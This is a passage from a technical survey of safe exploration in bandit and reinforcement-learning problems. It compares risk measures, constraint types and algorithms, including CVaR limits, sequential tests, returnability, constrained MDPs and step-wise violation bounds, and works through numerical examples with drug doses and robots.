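For linear bandits, *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) gives an algorithm whose probability of error falls exponentially with the budget, at the best possible rate. Doubling the budget therefore roughly squares the probability of error, so if it is 5% after 1,000 pulls, it is about 0.25% after 2,000. *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (2026) adapts successive rejects to a problem with grouped arms. Its algorithm has no parameters to tune and did better than the natural alternatives in several synthetic tests.

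A "feasible" arm in this work is one that meets the constraints, but an algorithm can find one without searching safely. Successive rejects begins by sampling every arm equally, whatever its risk. A trial that used it to compare five doses would give each dose to the same number of patients in the first phase, including any unsafe ones.

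## Rare and irreparable losses that a limit on the mean misses

A limit on an arm's mean risk does not constrain how the harm is spread over individual pulls. Suppose one drug always causes the patient 0.2 units of harm, while another causes none in 98% of cases and 10 units in the other 2%. Both have a mean of 0.2, so both satisfy a limit of β = 0.3 on the mean.

The second drug may look safer at first. If a learner gives it to 50 patients, there is a 36% chance that it harms none of them.

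### Averaging over the worst outcomes

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a cost is its average over the worst share q of outcomes. With q = 5%, the first drug has a CVaR of 0.2, because every outcome is the same. For the second drug, the worst 5% consists of the 2% of patients who suffer 10 units and another 3% who suffer nothing, so the average is 0.02 × 10 / 0.05 = 4. The general formula for a cost X is

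CVaR(X) = min over v of { v + E[max(X − v, 0)] / q }

The best v is the cost that separates the worst share q of outcomes from the rest. For the second drug, v is 0, so the formula gives 0 + 0.2/0.05 = 4, as before.

Some risk-averse bandit algorithms look for the arm with the lowest CVaR. Others maximise the mean reward among arms whose CVaR is below a limit, and a limit of 0.3 would rule out the second drug. In both cases the learner estimates the CVaR from the worst costs observed and puts a confidence bound around the estimate, much as UCB1 does with an average. This takes more data than estimating a mean, because the estimate uses only the worst 5% of pulls, or five observations after 100 pulls. After 100 pulls of the second drug, there is still a 13% chance that it has not harmed anyone.

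CVaR is also an average. A third drug that causes a loss of 10,000 units with probability 0.00002 has a mean loss of 0.2 and a CVaR of 4, the same as the second drug. To tell the two apart, a clinic would need a much smaller q, and then far more patients to estimate CVaR.

### A limit on the cost that occurs

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the cost that a patient really suffers. In every round, the cost C has to satisfy

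P(C ≤ β) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the chance of an excess that the user will accept. With β = 0.3 and δ = 5%, this allows the second drug, which exceeds the limit only 2% of the time. With δ = 1% it does not. The size of the excess makes no difference, so a cost of 10,000 counts the same as a cost of 10.

Their model is for problems where the choice of arm affects how unpredictable the outcome is, as when a robot that moves faster also becomes harder to predict. Each arm is a dose a between 0 and 1. For a patient with features x,

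reward = g(a)·(r(x) + noise)

cost = g(a)·(c(x) + noise)

Here r(x) and c(x) are the patient's mean reward and mean cost at the full dose. The learner must estimate both, but it knows the dose curve g in advance. The curve rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at the full dose, and doubling g doubles both the mean and the spread of the cost.

The learner therefore needs a margin for noise as well as for its own ignorance. Suppose the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation κ. Then a dose meets the constraint if

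g(a)·(c(x) + κ·√(2·ln(1/δ))) ≤ β

Take a patient for whom the full dose has a mean cost of 0.5, with κ = 0.2 and β = 0.3. A limit on the mean allows g to be as high as 0.6. The mean cost then equals the limit of 0.3, so if the noise is symmetric, about half of such patients exceed it. With δ = 5%, the condition above allows g to be only 0.30. If the noise is normal, this is stricter than necessary, because only about 0.7% of such patients would exceed the limit, rather than the permitted 5%.

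The algorithm, High Probability Constrained UCB, gives the first patient a dose that would be safe for any c(x) the model permits, which is g = 0.20 if c(x) is never above 1. Afterwards it divides each observed reward and cost by g(a) to get noisy measurements of r(x) and c(x), and fits a linear model to them. For each new patient, it uses the upper confidence bound on c(x) to find the largest safe dose. It gives that dose if the upper bound on r(x) is positive, and otherwise gives no dose.

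With high probability, every dose the algorithm classifies as safe meets the condition. For d features, the regret is of order d√T, ignoring logarithms, with a factor that grows as β shrinks. Dragazis and Pacchiano also prove a bound for non-linear rewards and costs. In both cases, regret is measured against a learner that is given r and c but must obey the same limit, so the regret excludes the reward lost to the limit itself. For the patient above, that loss is half the reward available under a limit on the mean.

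The constraint applies to each patient separately, so δ = 5% allows about 50 in 1,000 patients to exceed the limit. To be 95% sure that none of the 1,000 does, the user could set δ to 0.00005, which would lower the permitted g only from 0.30 to 0.22. The drop is this small because of the model's assumption that large deviations are extremely rare.

The drug that does 10 units of harm to 2% of patients needs a much larger κ. If the user knows only that harm at the full dose lies between 0 and 10, κ is 5, and with δ = 5% the learner must keep g at or below 0.024. At that dose even the worst outcome does 0.24 units of harm, which is within the limit. But a user who estimates κ from 50 patients might see no harm and so set κ far too low.

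The other strong assumption is that the noise shrinks with the dose, so that after dividing by g(a), we learn as much about a patient from a 1% dose as from the full dose. Measurement errors do not shrink this way. If a blood test is off by 0.1 whatever the dose, dividing by 0.01 turns the error into 10.

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm with one based on the 2024 method of Pacchiano and colleagues, which limits only the expected cost. For limits between 0.1 and 1, their algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. The other did so in 24% of rounds at the strictest limit and 13% at the loosest. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, since the older method was not designed to limit single outcomes. Still, the results show how often an algorithm designed to keep the average cost within a limit can exceed that limit in single rounds.

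Dragazis and Pacchiano also used NASA data on ageing lithium-ion batteries, with the current as the dose, the change in voltage as the reward and the temperature as the cost. A language model turned the previous five time steps into 2,048 numbers, which served as the context. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and then treated it as the true model. The test therefore shows how the learner performs when its linear model is right, but gives little evidence of whether a real battery would stay cool. They leave tests on clinical data for later work.

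### Discarding an arm after enough harm

*Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) treats harm as a yes-or-no event. Each arm has an unknown probability ν of causing harm when the learner pulls it, and is unsafe if ν exceeds a threshold β. The learner starts with all the arms and tries to discard the unsafe ones. Any other bandit algorithm can choose among the remaining arms.

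If β is zero, the learner discards an arm the first time it does harm. This rule never removes a safe arm, and it removes an unsafe one after 1/ν pulls on average. The drug that harms 2% of patients would last for about 50 patients, and one that harms one patient in 10,000 would last for about 10,000. In both cases, the drug harms exactly one patient before the learner drops it.

When β is above zero, a single harmful event proves nothing. The learner instead runs a sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test compares two explanations of an arm's record, a risk of β and a lower risk of β − ε. After each pull, the learner adds

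ln(β / (β − ε)) if there was harm

ln((1 − β) / (1 − β + ε)) if there was none

to the arm's score. The second number is negative, so harmless pulls lower the score. The learner discards the arm for good when the score reaches ln(1/α), where α is the chance it will accept of wrongly discarding an arm with a risk of β − ε or less.

In one example from Castellano and colleagues, β is 0.1, ε is 0.02 and α is 0.05, and three arms each have a risk of 0.2. A harmful pull adds 0.223 to an arm's score, a harmless one subtracts 0.022, and the learner discards the arm when its score reaches 3.0. Each of the three arms gains 0.027 per pull on average, so the learner needs about 110 pulls to discard one, and about 22 of those pulls do harm.

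The expected number of pulls of each unsafe arm is at most

1 + ln(1/α) / d(β‖β − ε)

where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Chen and colleagues also use. With M unsafe arms, the expected total is at most M times this, however long the run lasts. Chen and colleagues' lower bound, which grows with ln T, does not apply here, because the sequential test does not aim to do well on every problem. With probability up to α it discards the best safe arm and never goes back to it.

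The user chooses between the two kinds of error through ε and α. For β = 0.1, the formula gives:

| ε | α | Expected pulls of each unsafe arm, at most | Arms the guarantee protects | Share of these kept on average, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 1,184 | risk up to 0.08 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 146 | risk up to 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 79 | risk up to 0.05 | 80% |

An arm with a risk between β − ε and β is safe, but the test is not guaranteed to keep it. With ε = 0.05, the score of any arm with a risk above about 0.072 rises on average, so a learner that keeps pulling such an arm will eventually discard it.

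Castellano and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 arms with risks spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. In each setting, the learner eventually discarded every unsafe arm, and after that it made no more unsafe pulls and discarded no more safe arms. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, it discarded most unsafe arms in fewer pulls than the bound of about 112, because their risks were well above the limit.

The later paper, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, extends the bounds to any way of choosing among the remaining arms. It also states that unsafe events during learning are unavoidable with this approach. The test counts only whether harm occurred, so the definition of the event has to specify how severe the harm must be. With β = 0.1, the drug that does 10 units of harm to 2% of patients counts as safe. A clinic that could not accept this would have to test for severe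 harm separately, with a much lower β.

### Abstaining from unfamiliar cases

The test's bound on unsafe pulls offers little protection if one pull can do unlimited harm. Liaw and Plaut (2026) study this case in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, the learner sees an input x, a list of n numbers, and either acts or abstains. Acting means following an existing policy, such as a dosing rule that works well for the patients it came from. The reward for acting is at most 1 but has no lower limit. Abstaining always yields zero and reveals nothing about what acting would have yielded.

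Liaw and Plaut measure how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from zero, so an input of zero is entirely familiar. They assume that acting is beneficial at zero and that the mean reward of acting changes by at most L per unit of distance. The inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the learner knows L, the size of the noise and the length of the run.

Most of the methods described earlier rely on a limit to how much can be lost in one round. Conservative UCB, for example, builds up enough slack to cover an arm that yields nothing. Without such a limit, no amount of slack is enough, and even a small probability of exploring may be too large. Liaw and Plaut prove that a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Suppose the reward for acting is 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the input's distance from zero, and very distant inputs are common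 enough for the average distance to be infinite. Then the expected loss in that round is infinite too. UCB1 fails this way because it begins by trying every arm.

A second proof shows that even a cautious agent's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, or faster. Suppose all inputs lie at a distance of T from zero, and acting yields either 1 every time or 1 − LT every time. Trying the action once to find out which adds LT − 1 to the regret if the yield is 1 − LT, while never trying it leads to a regret of T if the yield is 1.

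Their algorithm draws a trusted region around zero, with a radius of ln T, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and keeps an average reward for each. In a given cube it acts until

average reward + confidence margin + L·√n·w < 0

where w is the side of the cube and the last term allows for differences within it. From then on it always abstains in that cube. Inside the region, then, the learner is as optimistic as UCB1, and all its caution lies in the choice of the radius. In a run of 500,000 rounds the radius is about 13. If L is 1, the mean loss from acting once is therefore never much more than 13, which the learner can make up in later rounds.

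The regret is at most of the order

T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

if L and the noise stay fixed. The first term is for learning inside the region and the second for what the learner misses outside it. Both grow more slowly than T, but the first may do so only just. Even with one-number inputs, and ignoring constants, it is larger than T itself until the run reaches about 25 million rounds, so for shorter runs the bound is no better than the one for always abstaining. It gets worse quickly as n rises.

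Liaw and Plaut's simulations better show when caution helps. Each input x was a single number drawn from either a normal distribution or a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often. The reward for acting was either 1 for every input or 1 − |x|. They compared their algorithm with always acting, always abstaining, and a version of UCB1 that divides the inputs into intervals but has no trusted region.

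When acting was good everywhere, UCB1 did well with both normal and Cauchy inputs. It also did well when the reward fell with distance but the inputs were normal, because extreme inputs were too rare to matter. UCB1 did terribly when the reward fell with distance and the inputs were Cauchy, while the cautious algorithm learned where to act. Caution therefore beats ordinary exploration when unfamiliar cases are both dangerous and fairly common. The cautious algorithm also did well in the other three settings, although it misses some reward there. About 5% of Cauchy inputs, for example, lie outside a radius of 13, and the learner gives up whatever it could have gained from them.

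The model fits irreparable harm less well than its motivation suggests. The radius grows with the length of the run, T, because a longer run leaves more time to make up for a loss. But a fatal dose does not become more acceptable when more patients follow. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, and suggest that states the learner can never escape may describe irreparable errors better.

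### Inferring danger or paying to find it

The same objection applies to all three methods. A learner can find out that an arm is dangerous by trying it, which may harm somebody, or it can infer the danger from other information, which requires an assumption about how that information relates to the danger. Liaw and Plaut illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell problem", from earlier work by Plaut and colleagues. One of two actions has an unlimited positive reward and the other an unlimited negative one, and nothing indicates which is which, so no algorithm can do better than guess.

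Dragazis and Pacchiano avoid the problem by assuming that small doses predict the effects of large ones. Their learner always has a harmless option, the zero dose, and a known curve connecting it to every other dose. SafeOpt similarly uses a seed set and a Lipschitz constant. If a drug is harmless up to some dose and lethal just above it, and the curve does not include that jump, the learner cannot predict the danger from the effects of small doses.

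Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining is harmless, which may not be true for a patient who needs treatment. They also assume that danger grows gradually with distance from familiar cases. Their learner makes no inference outside the trusted region, so it never learns whether acting there would have been safe. Other researchers let the learner ask a human mentor about unfamiliar cases. They don't have to assume that abstaining is harmless, but they need the mentor to be available and right.

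Castellano and colleagues assume nothing about how the arms are related, and even under their strictest rule, their learner identifies an unsafe arm only when that arm does harm. If the arms are 20 untested drugs and five of them can kill, the learner will identify all five, but each will have killed one person.

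## How Markov decision processes define danger

Liaw and Plaut suggest that states a learner can never leave may describe irreparable harm better than very large losses do. Many MDP researchers use such states and tell the agent which ones they are. A predefined list of unsafe states is one of several ways to define danger in an MDP. The table gives the main ones. In it, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, U is the set of unsafe states, and c is a cost that measures danger.

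| What the designer limits | Formula | What the agent needs in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of ever entering an unsafe state | P(sₜ ∈ U for some t) ≤ β | A way to recognise unsafe states |
| Chance of failing to get home when recalled | P(agent gets back to s₀) ≥ δ | A home state s₀ and beliefs about where actions lead |
| Expected total cost | E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ budget | A cost signal, and for some methods a policy that already meets the budget |
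| Cost in each step | c(sₜ) ≤ β for every t | A cost signal and a starting state from which a safe policy exists |
| Nothing, but entering U carries a penalty | maximise the expected total reward, penalties included | A way to recognise unsafe states, and a large enough penalty |

### Error states

An agent controlling a chemical plant might be rewarded for the plant's yield, but the plant can explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, call such outcomes error states. A run ends when it reaches an error state, and a policy's risk is the probability of reaching one. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose risk is at most a threshold β. They set β above zero because an agent usually cannot avoid error states completely.

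Here the list of unsafe states itself comes from thresholds on temperature and pressure. The agent can read both off its current state, whereas it would have to estimate the mean reward of an untried drug.

Geibel and Wysotzki turn the risk into an expected total so that standard learning methods can estimate it. They charge a cost of 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise. If 3% of runs end in an error, the expected cost is 0.03, the same as the risk. Their algorithm then looks for policies that maximise

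ξ · (expected reward) − risk

and raises the weight ξ until the risk exceeds β. They used it to control a tank with random inflows, where the outflow had to stay near a target and the level and concentrations had to stay within set ranges. The algorithm is a heuristic, and they do not guarantee that it converges in problems with continuous states like this one.

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, consider the same kind of problem. In one of their examples, the agent can take a gamble that earns 1 and leads to a failure state half the time, or stop safely and earn nothing more. If it survives the gamble, it faces the same choice again. With β = 0.6, it can gamble once, for a risk of 0.5, but planning to gamble twice would raise the risk to 0.75. The best policy gambles once and, if the agent survives,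 gambles again with probability 0.4:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

As with bandits that limit the expected risk of a random choice, randomising lets the agent use its whole risk allowance. The example also shows why the agent has to update its limit as it goes. It may accept a risk of 0.6 at the start, but only 0.2 after surviving the first gamble, because the runs that failed have already used up the rest of the allowance.

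Brázdil and colleagues' algorithm builds a tree of possible futures, predicts the reward and risk beyond the tree with a learned model, and chooses the probability of each action by linear programming. They ran it on problems with up to about 6.5 million states, while the largest problem in an earlier paper with formal guarantees had 752 states. But because the algorithm relies on learned predictions, it does not guarantee that the true risk stays below the limit β.

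### Being able to get back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety by whether an agent can return from the states it visits, without naming any states as bad. Similarly, a skier who doesn't know the area avoids going down into a valley with no lift, even if nothing in the valley is dangerous.

Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. In such an environment, no mistake is permanent. This assumption fails for most physical systems. For example, a helicopter that has crashed cannot take off again.

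Moldovan and Abbeel instead suppose that an operator may recall the agent at some random time. A policy is δ-safe if the agent can then return to its home state with probability at least δ. (SafeOpt uses δ for the permitted chance of failure.) The probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

They argue that a list of safe states, or even of safe actions in each state, cannot replace this definition, because safety also depends on how often the agent takes an action. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of trapping the agent permanently each time. With δ = 0.8, the agent may take it twice, since it would still get home with probability 0.81. A third time would reduce this to 0.73, so whether the action is safe depends on the policy.

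They also reject two weaker conditions. One requires only that some way back exists. That is not enough if there are two possible paths, only one leads back, and the agent doesn't know which. The other condition replaces the agent's uncertainty with an average model of the environment. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it can climb a slope. In reality, either every attempt will succeed or none will, but in the average model each attempt succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to reach the top eventually.

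Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for the general problem. They therefore solve a stricter version in two stages:

1. The agent plans the best route home from every state. It uses the average model, but subtracts a charge for each move whose outcome is uncertain. In their terrain experiments, a move that succeeds with probability p has a charge of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for p = 1/2 and zero if the agent is sure of the outcome. The result is a lower bound on the chance of getting home.
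2. The agent plans the most informative trip for which the expected value of this bound at the time of recall, minus similar charges for the outward journey, is at least δ.

The agent takes one action, updates its beliefs and plans again. Its penalties for risk are conservative, so it sometimes rejects acceptable moves. In one test, a move left a 20% chance of not getting home, but the method estimated 40%. The agent therefore made the move only if δ, the required chance of getting home, was 0.6 or less.

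In these tests, the agent explored a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. It could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of neighbouring squares. Agents that followed the safety constraint explored more of the grid than those that didn't, because the others often dropped into places they couldn't leave.

A second experiment simulated a rover on a real map of Mars, covering 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel measured exploration by how much the rover reduced the uncertainty of its height map (its entropy) in 15,000 steps:

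| Required chance of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
| --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. An agent that used the average model without the penalties did just as badly, even with a requirement of 0.98. Safety often reduces performance in bandit problems, where a learner can always pull another arm after a bad choice. Here the agent learned more with moderate caution, because a trapped rover stops exploring.

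The method works only if the agent can learn about places before it enters them. The rover could measure slopes from a distance, much as SafeOpt infers the rewards of nearby arms. Returnability does not rule out every kind of harm. A robot that injures someone and then returns has met the condition, so a designer may need to add a limit on the harm itself. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework allows such limits, for example on the chance that the agent leaves a predefined safe set.

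### A budget for the whole run

A constrained MDP limits the expected total cost of a run. Suppose a run has 100 steps, the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, and the budget is 10. The agent can meet the budget by incurring a cost of 0.1 at every step, or the maximum cost at ten steps and zero at the other 90. It can also incur the maximum cost at every step in one run out of ten, if the other nine runs have zero cost. The budget therefore permits individual visits to the most dangerous states, just as an average-risk constraint in a bandit problem permits individual dangerous pulls.

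Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in many applications, such as robot motion planning, resource allocation and finance, it is more natural to define safety over a whole trajectory than for each state and action. This is convincing when the constraint limits something like wear or fuel use, where only the total matters, but less convincing when it limits collisions.

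The usual way to keep to the budget is to subtract the cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight that the algorithm adjusts, much like the penalty λ in EXP4.R. Chow and colleagues point out that the resulting policy is safe only in the limit, with little assurance about what the agent does during training. Their own method starts with a baseline policy that already meets the budget. It uses this policy to construct a Lyapunov function L, which gives each state an allowance for future costs. The allowance of the starting state is at most the budget, and in every state the agent's policy has to satisfy

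c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s)

where s′ is the next state. Suppose the current state has an allowance of 5 and a cost of 1. The agent may then choose only actions, or mixtures of actions, after which the expected allowance is 4 or less. If it follows this rule everywhere, its expected total cost cannot exceed the budget. The rule limits what the agent can do in each state, but it does not limit the cost of any single step to a fixed β.

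The baseline also affects performance. Chow and colleagues prove that the rule permits an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to that policy. With a poor baseline, the agent stays within the budget but may miss the best policy that the budget allows.

### A limit at every step

To prevent safe steps from making up for dangerous ones, Xiong, Du and Huang, in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023), add up only the excess in each step:

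Σₜ max(c(sₜ) − β, 0)

This is the positive violation from the work on adversarial bandits, applied to states. The agent doesn't know the cost c(s) of a state and sees only a noisy measurement of it on arrival. The unsafe set is

{s : c(s) > β}

so, as in Sui and colleagues' bandit problem, it follows from a threshold on an unknown function. Unsafe states in an MDP therefore do not have to come from a predefined list.

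The agent also has to learn which harmless states lead to unsafe ones. A car approaching a sharp bend too fast may still be on the road, but no action is certain to keep it there. Xiong and colleagues call such states potentially unsafe and find them by working backwards from the last step of a run. They start with the unsafe states, add every state in which each available action has some chance of leading into the set, and repeat this for each earlier step. If the starting state ends up in the set, no policy is completely safe, so they assume it does not.

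Their algorithm, SUCBVI, is optimistic, like Chen and colleagues' bandit algorithm. It treats a state as unsafe only if the lower confidence bound on the state's cost is above β, and it assumes that an action can lead only to states it has already led to. Before each run, it updates the set of potentially unsafe states, then looks for the highest reward among the actions that seem to avoid them. The agent does not need a known safe action in each state, but it will enter some unsafe states while it learns.

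Suppose there are S states, A actions and H steps in each run, and the agent takes T steps in total. With high probability, ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

regret: √(H²SAT)

violation: √(ST) + S²AH²

These rates are from the theorem, while the abstract gives a regret of √(H³SAT). With 100 states, four actions, runs of ten steps and a million steps in total, the theorem's regret bound is 200,000, or 0.2 per step. The √(ST) part of the violation is 10,000, or 0.01 per step.

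The S²AH² term is 4 million, more than any agent could incur in a million steps, so the bound is useless for a run of this length. This term comes from transitions that the agent has not seen before, each of which may spoil the rest of a run. It allows for every action leading to every state, but a robot that can only move between neighbouring rooms would encounter far fewer new transitions.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with low enough regret on all problems must have a violation of order √(ST) on some problem. An algorithm therefore cannot remove that part of the bound without giving up reward. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap g, the agent can recognise unsafe states faster, and the √(ST) part becomes S/g, which does not grow with T.

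In experiments, SUCBVI's reward converged to that of the best policy that never enters an unsafe state. Three algorithms for constrained MDPs instead converged to policies that kept only the expected violation low.

### How large a penalty has to be

A designer can also leave the agent's objective unchanged and give unsafe states a large negative reward. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer still doesn't know how likely an accident is. They also think it inappropriate to measure a potentially fatal explosion on the same scale as a plant's yield. But an agent that only maximises reward is simpler to train, so it is useful to know when a penalty works.

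*ROSARL*, by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), illustrates the problem with a chain of four states. In the simplest version, actions always work as intended and the agent earns −1 for each move. One action takes it to an unsafe state, where the run ends. The other takes it to a safe state, and a second move takes it to the goal, for a total of −2. If entering the unsafe state also earns −1, the agent maximises its reward by going there. It takes the safe route only if the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

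For the general case, Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose that the reward for entering an unsafe state should be just below

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max)·D/C}

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D is the longest expected time until a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually end it. C measures how much the choice of policy can change the chance of a safe ending. The agent can gain at most about (R_max − R_min)·D in other rewards by taking more risk. The penalty has to outweigh this gain even if the riskier policy raises the chance of an unsafe ending only by C.

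In the chain, rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 2 and C is 1, so the formula gives −2. If actions fail a quarter of the time, C falls to 0.5 and the formula gives −4. The agent needs a larger penalty because its choice now has less effect on whether it reaches the unsafe state.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues go too far when they also claim that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe. Suppose rewards can range from −1 to 0, and the agent has to choose between a safe exit that pays 0 and an unsafe one that pays −0.5. The formula requires a reward below −1 for the unsafe exit, but the agent already prefers the safe one. The formula also gives no finite penalty if two different policies are equally safe, because C, the smallest difference in safety between any two policies, is then zero. It is therefore better used as a sufficient penalty for problems where C is above zero than as an exact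 threshold.

Since C and D are hard to measure, the paper's algorithm estimates the penalty during training from the difference between the lowest and highest values the agent has predicted for any state. In tests, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and a collision ended the run. The algorithm failed much less often than a standard algorithm and two methods for constrained MDPs, but it also earned less reward.

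A penalty above the bound makes the agent minimise the chance of an accident, however much reward it loses. A designer who would accept a 1% risk for much better performance needs a limit on risk like Geibel and Wysotzki's. The theory also covers only unsafe states that end the run, and it treats them all as equally bad, whether a robot breaks a vase or hits a baby.

Penalties can also make an agent too cautious during training. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross an island without entering the water. After some early failures, it overestimated the danger everywhere. It stayed dry by moving back and forth between a few squares near the start, and never learned to reach the goal consistently. When they gave the agent each square's distance from the water, it explored more and learned to reach the goal.

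In most environments the agent does not have this information, so Mani and colleagues train a separate model to predict it. After each run, they label every state with the number of steps the agent took from there to reach an unsafe state. The model learns from these labels to predict the probability of reaching an unsafe state in one step, two steps and so on, and the agent receives these probabilities as part of its state. In four simulated tasks, including driving and handling a pen with a robot hand, agents with this extra input learned faster and failed less during training.

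The method reduces failures but does not guarantee safety. The agent also recognises an unsafe state only when it gets a cost signal or the run ends, so it has to fail before it can start learning from failures. One of the standard methods in the comparison dropped the pen about 6,700 times during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

### Which definitions convert into which

Wachi and colleagues' survey compares seven ways to write a safety constraint and proves that some are special cases of others. The simplest conversion turns a list of unsafe states into a cost c(s), which is 1 for every state on the list and 0 for all others. The expected total cost is then the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so Wachi and colleagues treat a limit on these visits as a special case of a constrained MDP. Unlike a list, a cost can also express degrees of danger.

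A limit on the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is harder to convert. This chance is never higher than the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so keeping the expected number below β is enough, but it may be too strict. Suppose a policy enters an unsafe area in 5% of runs and stays for ten steps each time. The expected number of visits is 0.5, which exceeds a limit of β = 0.1 on expected visits, although the chance of entering the area is only 0.05. Geibel and Wysotzki avoid this difference by ending each run at the first error, so each run includes at most one visit to an unsafe state.

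Wachi and colleagues also convert a budget for the whole run into a limit on each step, by requiring that no step cost more than what is left of the budget. Without discounting of future costs, the condition is

c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ budget − Σₖ<ₜ c(sₖ, aₖ)

If the budget is 2 and the agent has already used 1.5, the next step may have a cost of at most 0.5. Since costs are never negative, an agent that obeys this limit at every step also stays within the total budget. But the limit depends on the costs so far, so the agent must track the remaining budget. At the start of the run the limit is 2, which allows even a step with the maximum cost of 1. The conversion therefore helps with designing algorithms, but it does not protect every step as a fixed β would.

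The survey divides the constraints into those that limit an expected value and those that must hold with probability 1. In each group, the most general form is a per-step limit that may change over time. Constraints that must hold with probability 1 usually give more safety and less reward. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms for limits on the total cost usually aim for safety only after training, while those for fixed or changing per-step limits typically try to guarantee it during training too.

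The survey's system of conversions does not cover returnability. Moldovan and Abbeel's method partly connects it to that system, because the method's second stage is a constrained MDP. However, the numbers in that constraint come from the agent's current estimate of its chances of returning, so they change as it discovers new routes and obstacles.

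## What changes when a choice affects later choices

The usual contrast between bandits and MDPs combines two separate differences. The first is whether the learner knows beforehand what is dangerous or has to find out from a signal with a threshold. The second is whether its actions change the state it faces next. There are problems with each of the four combinations of these properties.

SafeOpt has to learn which arms fall below the threshold, and its choices do not affect later rounds. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent moves between states, but it can recognise the error states from the start. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, face both difficulties at once. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, moves between states and has to learn which of them are below a threshold. The remaining combination is a known limit with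 no change of state. Sun and colleagues describe a 2012 method of this kind by Mahdavi and colleagues, in which the same known limit applies in every round. (It is not strictly a bandit method, because after each round the learner sees what every possible decision would have cost.)

| | The learner knows the limit or the unsafe set beforehand | The learner has to find out what is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
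| Actions do not change the state | Mahdavi and colleagues' method | SafeOpt |
| Actions change the state | Geibel and Wysotzki's error states | SafeMDP |

A bandit learner that knows which arms are unsafe can stay safe by avoiding them, but an MDP agent that knows every dangerous state may still have to learn which actions lead there.

### A trap

An example MDP has two states and a reward threshold of h = 0.5. In state 1, action a yields 0.6 and keeps the agent there. Action b yields 0.9 and moves the agent to state 2, where every action yields 0 and the agent stays forever.

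If the threshold applies only to the immediate reward, both actions meet it, and b looks better. A safe bandit learner that treated a and b as two arms would choose b and then have no acceptable choice left. Over ten steps, it would earn 0.9 in total, while always choosing a would earn 6.

To rule b out, the agent has to work backwards from the danger, as Xiong and colleagues' agent does. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, give the rule for runs with a fixed number of steps. In their version, each action has a mean cost c, which must not exceed β. If Vₜ is the set of safe states at step t and Aₜ(s) is the set of safe actions in state s, then

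Aₜ(s) = {a : cₜ(s, a) ≤ β, and every possible next state is in Vₜ₊₁}

Vₜ = {s : Aₜ(s) is not empty}

The calculation works backward from the end of the run, when every state counts as safe. In the trap example, let the cost be 1 minus the reward, so that β is 0.5. State 2 has no acceptable action, so the rule removes it at every step. The rule also removes b, which leads to state 2, at every step except the last, because the run then ends before the agent has to act in state 2. This means b is never safe if the run never ends. For a run of ten steps, the best safe policy chooses a nine times and then b, for a total of 6.3.

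The rule covers every possible next state, however unlikely. If b led to state 2 only 1% of the time and otherwise back to state 1, the rule would still remove b from every step but the last. The 1% risk accumulates, so an agent that kept choosing b would have a 63% chance of being trapped within 100 steps. Geibel and Wysotzki's limit on the total chance of an error is more flexible, and a limit of 5% would allow the agent to choose b five times.

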